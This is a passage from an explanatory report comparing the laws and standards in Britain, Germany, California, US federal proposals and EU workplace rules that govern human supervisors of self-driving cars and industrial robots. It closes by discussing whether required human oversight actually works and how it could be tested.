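Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot make up for unreliable software by telling someone to watch the road. A car like Uber's test vehicle would not qualify, and its safety driver would remain responsible as a driver.

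Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take the controls but does not have to watch. When the car needs this person to drive, it issues a transition demand and allows a set period for the takeover. It must keep driving safely during that period and be able to deal with a person who does not respond.

While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it runs a red light. This immunity ends when the user takes control or the transition period runs out. The Act does not set the length of that period in seconds. A period based on the average takeover time would make slower drivers liable for a car they were not yet ready to control.

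Other cars will have no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. One company may hold both roles. When a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer compensates the victims and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

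Much of the practical detail, including the operators' staffing and training, depends on regulations made under the Act. In June 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" is on call. The supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and to approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes.

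If a delivery van blocks the lane and the driverless vehicle would have to cross a solid line to pass it, the vehicle stops, suggests the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to approve or decline it. If the vehicle determines that the supervisor's manoeuvre would endanger someone, it must refuse and put itself into a minimal risk condition. The supervisor must then contact any passengers without delay.

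The law is unusually specific about the supervisor's tasks, and a 2022 ordinance adds requirements for technical qualifications and training. But the phrase "without delay" sets no specific time limit, and neither text limits how many vehicles one supervisor may cover. A technical supervisor with 100 vehicles might do every task correctly and still leave passengers waiting for 20 minutes after a power cut.

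The vehicle's registered holder must arrange the supervision and is liable for injuries even when not at fault. The holder's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor. A supervisor who approves a plainly dangerous manoeuvre can be at fault, but an injured pedestrian does not have to prove the supervisor's fault to receive compensation.

### California's hotlines and fleet limits

California changed its rules after several years of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) dates the new regulations to 28 April 2026 and calls them the most significant update since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018.

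Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to maintain a dedicated emergency line and answer it within 30 seconds, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). They must also respond to emergency geofencing instructions to keep cars out of an area. Each driverless car also needs a two-way voice link so that an official beside it can talk to a remote human operator, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

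During the 2025 power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent hours on the line. Under the 30-second rule, they would have waited less than 16 minutes in total. The rule does less for the cars, because their requests were in a different queue. A company could answer every dispatcher promptly and still take 20 minutes to reply to a car at a junction where the traffic lights are out.

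Police officers in California can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the notice goes to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond. The state had already required companies testing driverless cars to train their remote operators and certify that those operators held the right class of licence.

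California's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may operate, and how many it may run, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This may be the most useful new power for controlling the number of cars per supervisor, although it does not mention supervisors. If a company's agents could not keep up in an emergency, the department could limit the size of its fleet until they could. Manufacturers must also report immobilised vehicles, which should help officials recognise such a company.

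### The federal proposals of July 2026

The United States has no national standard for remote supervision, but several proposals appeared in July 2026. On 8 July NHTSA wrote to developers about what it called a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that NHTSA set no performance standard in the letter and only asked developers to bring solutions to a meeting. On 30 July the agency announced work on a national performance standard and its first update of federal guidance since 2017, with remote assistance among the topics.

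Congressman Kevin Mullin's bill, the *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is more exact. Companies would have to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, at any hour, starting 90 days after the bill became law. After 180 days they would have to comply with geofence notices within two minutes. The government could impose civil penalties on companies that broke these rules.

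*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Mullin announced the bill at a San Francisco fire station after a series of incidents in which Waymo cars stalled or needed towing. This origin explains why the bill's two time limits protect firefighters and police officers from being ignored, and why the hotline is only for them. The bill would not give a passenger stuck on an expressway, as in Wuhan, the right to a quick answer.

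The bill defines remote human personnel as people outside the vehicle who have situational awareness of it and can move, direct or immobilise it. People on call would find this definition hard to meet because they normally start without situational awareness. The bill doesn't require them to be trained, limit the number of cars they cover or set a time limit for responding to a car. Someone could answer a call in five seconds and then take ten minutes to find a colleague who can move the vehicle.

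Compliance with a geofence notice may also depend on those colleagues. Most cars could leave the area by themselves, but a car already waiting for advice could not. To meet the two-minute limit, a company would need spare agents during the kind of event that makes many cars ask for help at once.

The bill is still a proposal, and it will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Fischer thought in July that lawmakers might add its provisions to a larger transport bill.

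### Robots at work

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part is for robot manufacturers, and its second is for the firms that install a robot with its gripper, fences and other equipment. It covers ways to protect people nearby, such as limiting the robot's speed and force, keeping it at a distance, and stopping it when someone comes too close. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but a firm that ignored it might find it harder to defend itself after an injury.

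A warehouse could follow the standard closely and still have poor supervision by exception. The standard can help keep a robot arm from crushing a worker who walks up to it, but it does not ensure that a remote supervisor with 20 robots will notice that one has been loading damaged boxes for an hour.

Employers' general duties fill part of the gap. A 1989 EU directive on health and safety at work requires employers to assess risks, train their workers and adapt the work to the individual. It mentions reducing monotonous work, and watching a robot that rarely fails can fairly be called monotonous. An employer who schedules two-hour watches would struggle to show that it had adapted the work to the person.

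The directive also bars employers from putting a worker at a disadvantage for acting to avert serious and imminent danger when no superior is available, unless the worker acted carelessly or negligently. This should protect someone who stops a robot arm moving towards a colleague, even if the arm would have missed. It probably does not protect someone who stops the robot because a box looks loose, and a bonus scheme does the most harm in these less urgent cases.

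American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots, so inspectors rely on this duty and on broader rules about machines. A general duty covers arrangements that lawmakers did not foresee, but employers may learn what it requires only after an inspection or an injury.

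### Why a stop button is not enough

An emergency stop is the easiest part of supervision to inspect, because the inspector can press the button and see whether the robot stops. EU machinery law treats the button as a back-up to other safeguards, not as a substitute for them.

The button works only if somebody notices the danger, understands it, can reach the button and feels free to press it. Suppose an arm moves at 1.5 metres per second and the worker beside it takes one second to react. The arm travels 1.5 metres before it begins to stop. If the worker looks away for three seconds first, the arm could travel six metres, though it would probably hit something before then. A remote supervisor may not be able to see the arm.

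Stopping can also be the wrong action, as with the pinned hand or the car beyond a blind bend. Most exceptions are not emergencies. A supervisor who has to choose a flat patch of film needs a clear image and some knowledge of the robot, and a stop button provides neither.

### The rules compared

The table shows what each rule requires of the human backup. A dash means the rule appears to set no specific requirement. The last column lists the party that mainly faces penalties or claims, though a court may hold others liable too.

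| Rule | Who must be available | How quickly | Training | Machines per person | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People assigned by the deployer | – | "Necessary" training and competence | – | Provider and deployer |
| Machinery Regulation | Remote supervisor, where relevant | – | – | – | Manufacturer |
| UK, with user-in-charge | Person in the car | Within the transition period | Driving licence | One | Insurer first; user is immune from driving offences while the car drives |
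| UK, no user-in-charge | Licensed operator | – | Left to regulations | – | Insurer first; operator and authorised entity answer to the regulator |
| Germany | Technical supervisor | Without delay | Technical qualification and training | – | Vehicle's holder |
| California | Hotline staff and remote operator | 30 seconds for emergency callers | Training and licence for remote test operators | – | Manufacturer |
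| US federal bill | Hotline staff and remote personnel | 30 seconds for emergency callers; 2 minutes for geofences | – | – | Manufacturer or operator |
| ISO 10218:2025 | – | – | Information for users | – | – |
| EU employers' duties | – | – | Adequate safety training | – | Employer |

In the table, only the British user-in-charge has a fixed number of machines per person, because that person has to sit in the car. There is a case for leaving the number open, since one person might safely back up 50 robots that rarely call and can wait, but only three that call often and cannot wait. No single ratio would suit both groups. A maximum waiting time would, but the table gives waiting times in numbers only for emergency services, not for the machines.

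The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by a robot's faulty software can sue the manufacturer without proving negligence. This gives manufacturers a reason to improve the robot itself as well as the instructions to its supervisor.

### Can a human backup make an unsafe system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He also concluded that the policies still make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch the errors.

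Green was writing about software that advises officials on matters such as bail and benefits, but the argument applies well to robots too. Uber's software could be on the road partly because a trained person sat in the driver's seat. Without her, the one-second braking delay would have been much harder to defend. Meeting a duty to appoint a supervisor also costs a company far less than fixing its software.

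The British test for self-driving cars avoids much of this problem because the car has to be safe without anyone watching it. Germany's requirement that the vehicle reach a minimal risk condition by itself has a similar effect. Green's objection is more damaging to a rule that requires somebody to be present but doesn't say what that person must achieve. Article 14 lies between the two, since it requires oversight to be effective but doesn't define how effective.

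Instead of requiring a competent supervisor, lawmakers could require employers to show that their supervisors catch at least 90% of simulated failures, tested without warning on ordinary shifts. Green proposes something similar: agencies should produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it.

Such a test is practical, since 29 simulated failures at one per shift would take about six weeks. Supervisors who caught only 90% of failures would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29, so a perfect score is good evidence that the true rate is higher. But the test is harsh for an individual, because someone who catches 97% of failures would still probably miss at least one. Pooling a larger number of tests across the whole crew, and allowing a few misses, would be fairer and would put the duty on the employer.

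Human oversight is easier to test with robots than with the algorithms Green studied, because a trainer knows whether a simulated box was slipping, while an official may never learn whether a bail decision was right. Similar tests of remote assistance could use recorded street scenes with known correct answers. The companies currently will not disclose even how many answers their agents give.

A performance test has its own weaknesses. An employer that chooses the simulated failures will be tempted to choose easy ones, so a regulator or an independent tester should choose them. Even an independent tester will leave out failures that nobody has imagined. Speed is also easier to measure than judgement, and under a rule that measured only speed, a quick "No" about the school bus would have earned the top score.

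The test result also has to have consequences. If a crew fails and the robots carry on as before, people can use the test as another reason to call the system safe. California's power to limit a fleet suggests that a better response is to reduce the number of robots until the supervisors can pass.
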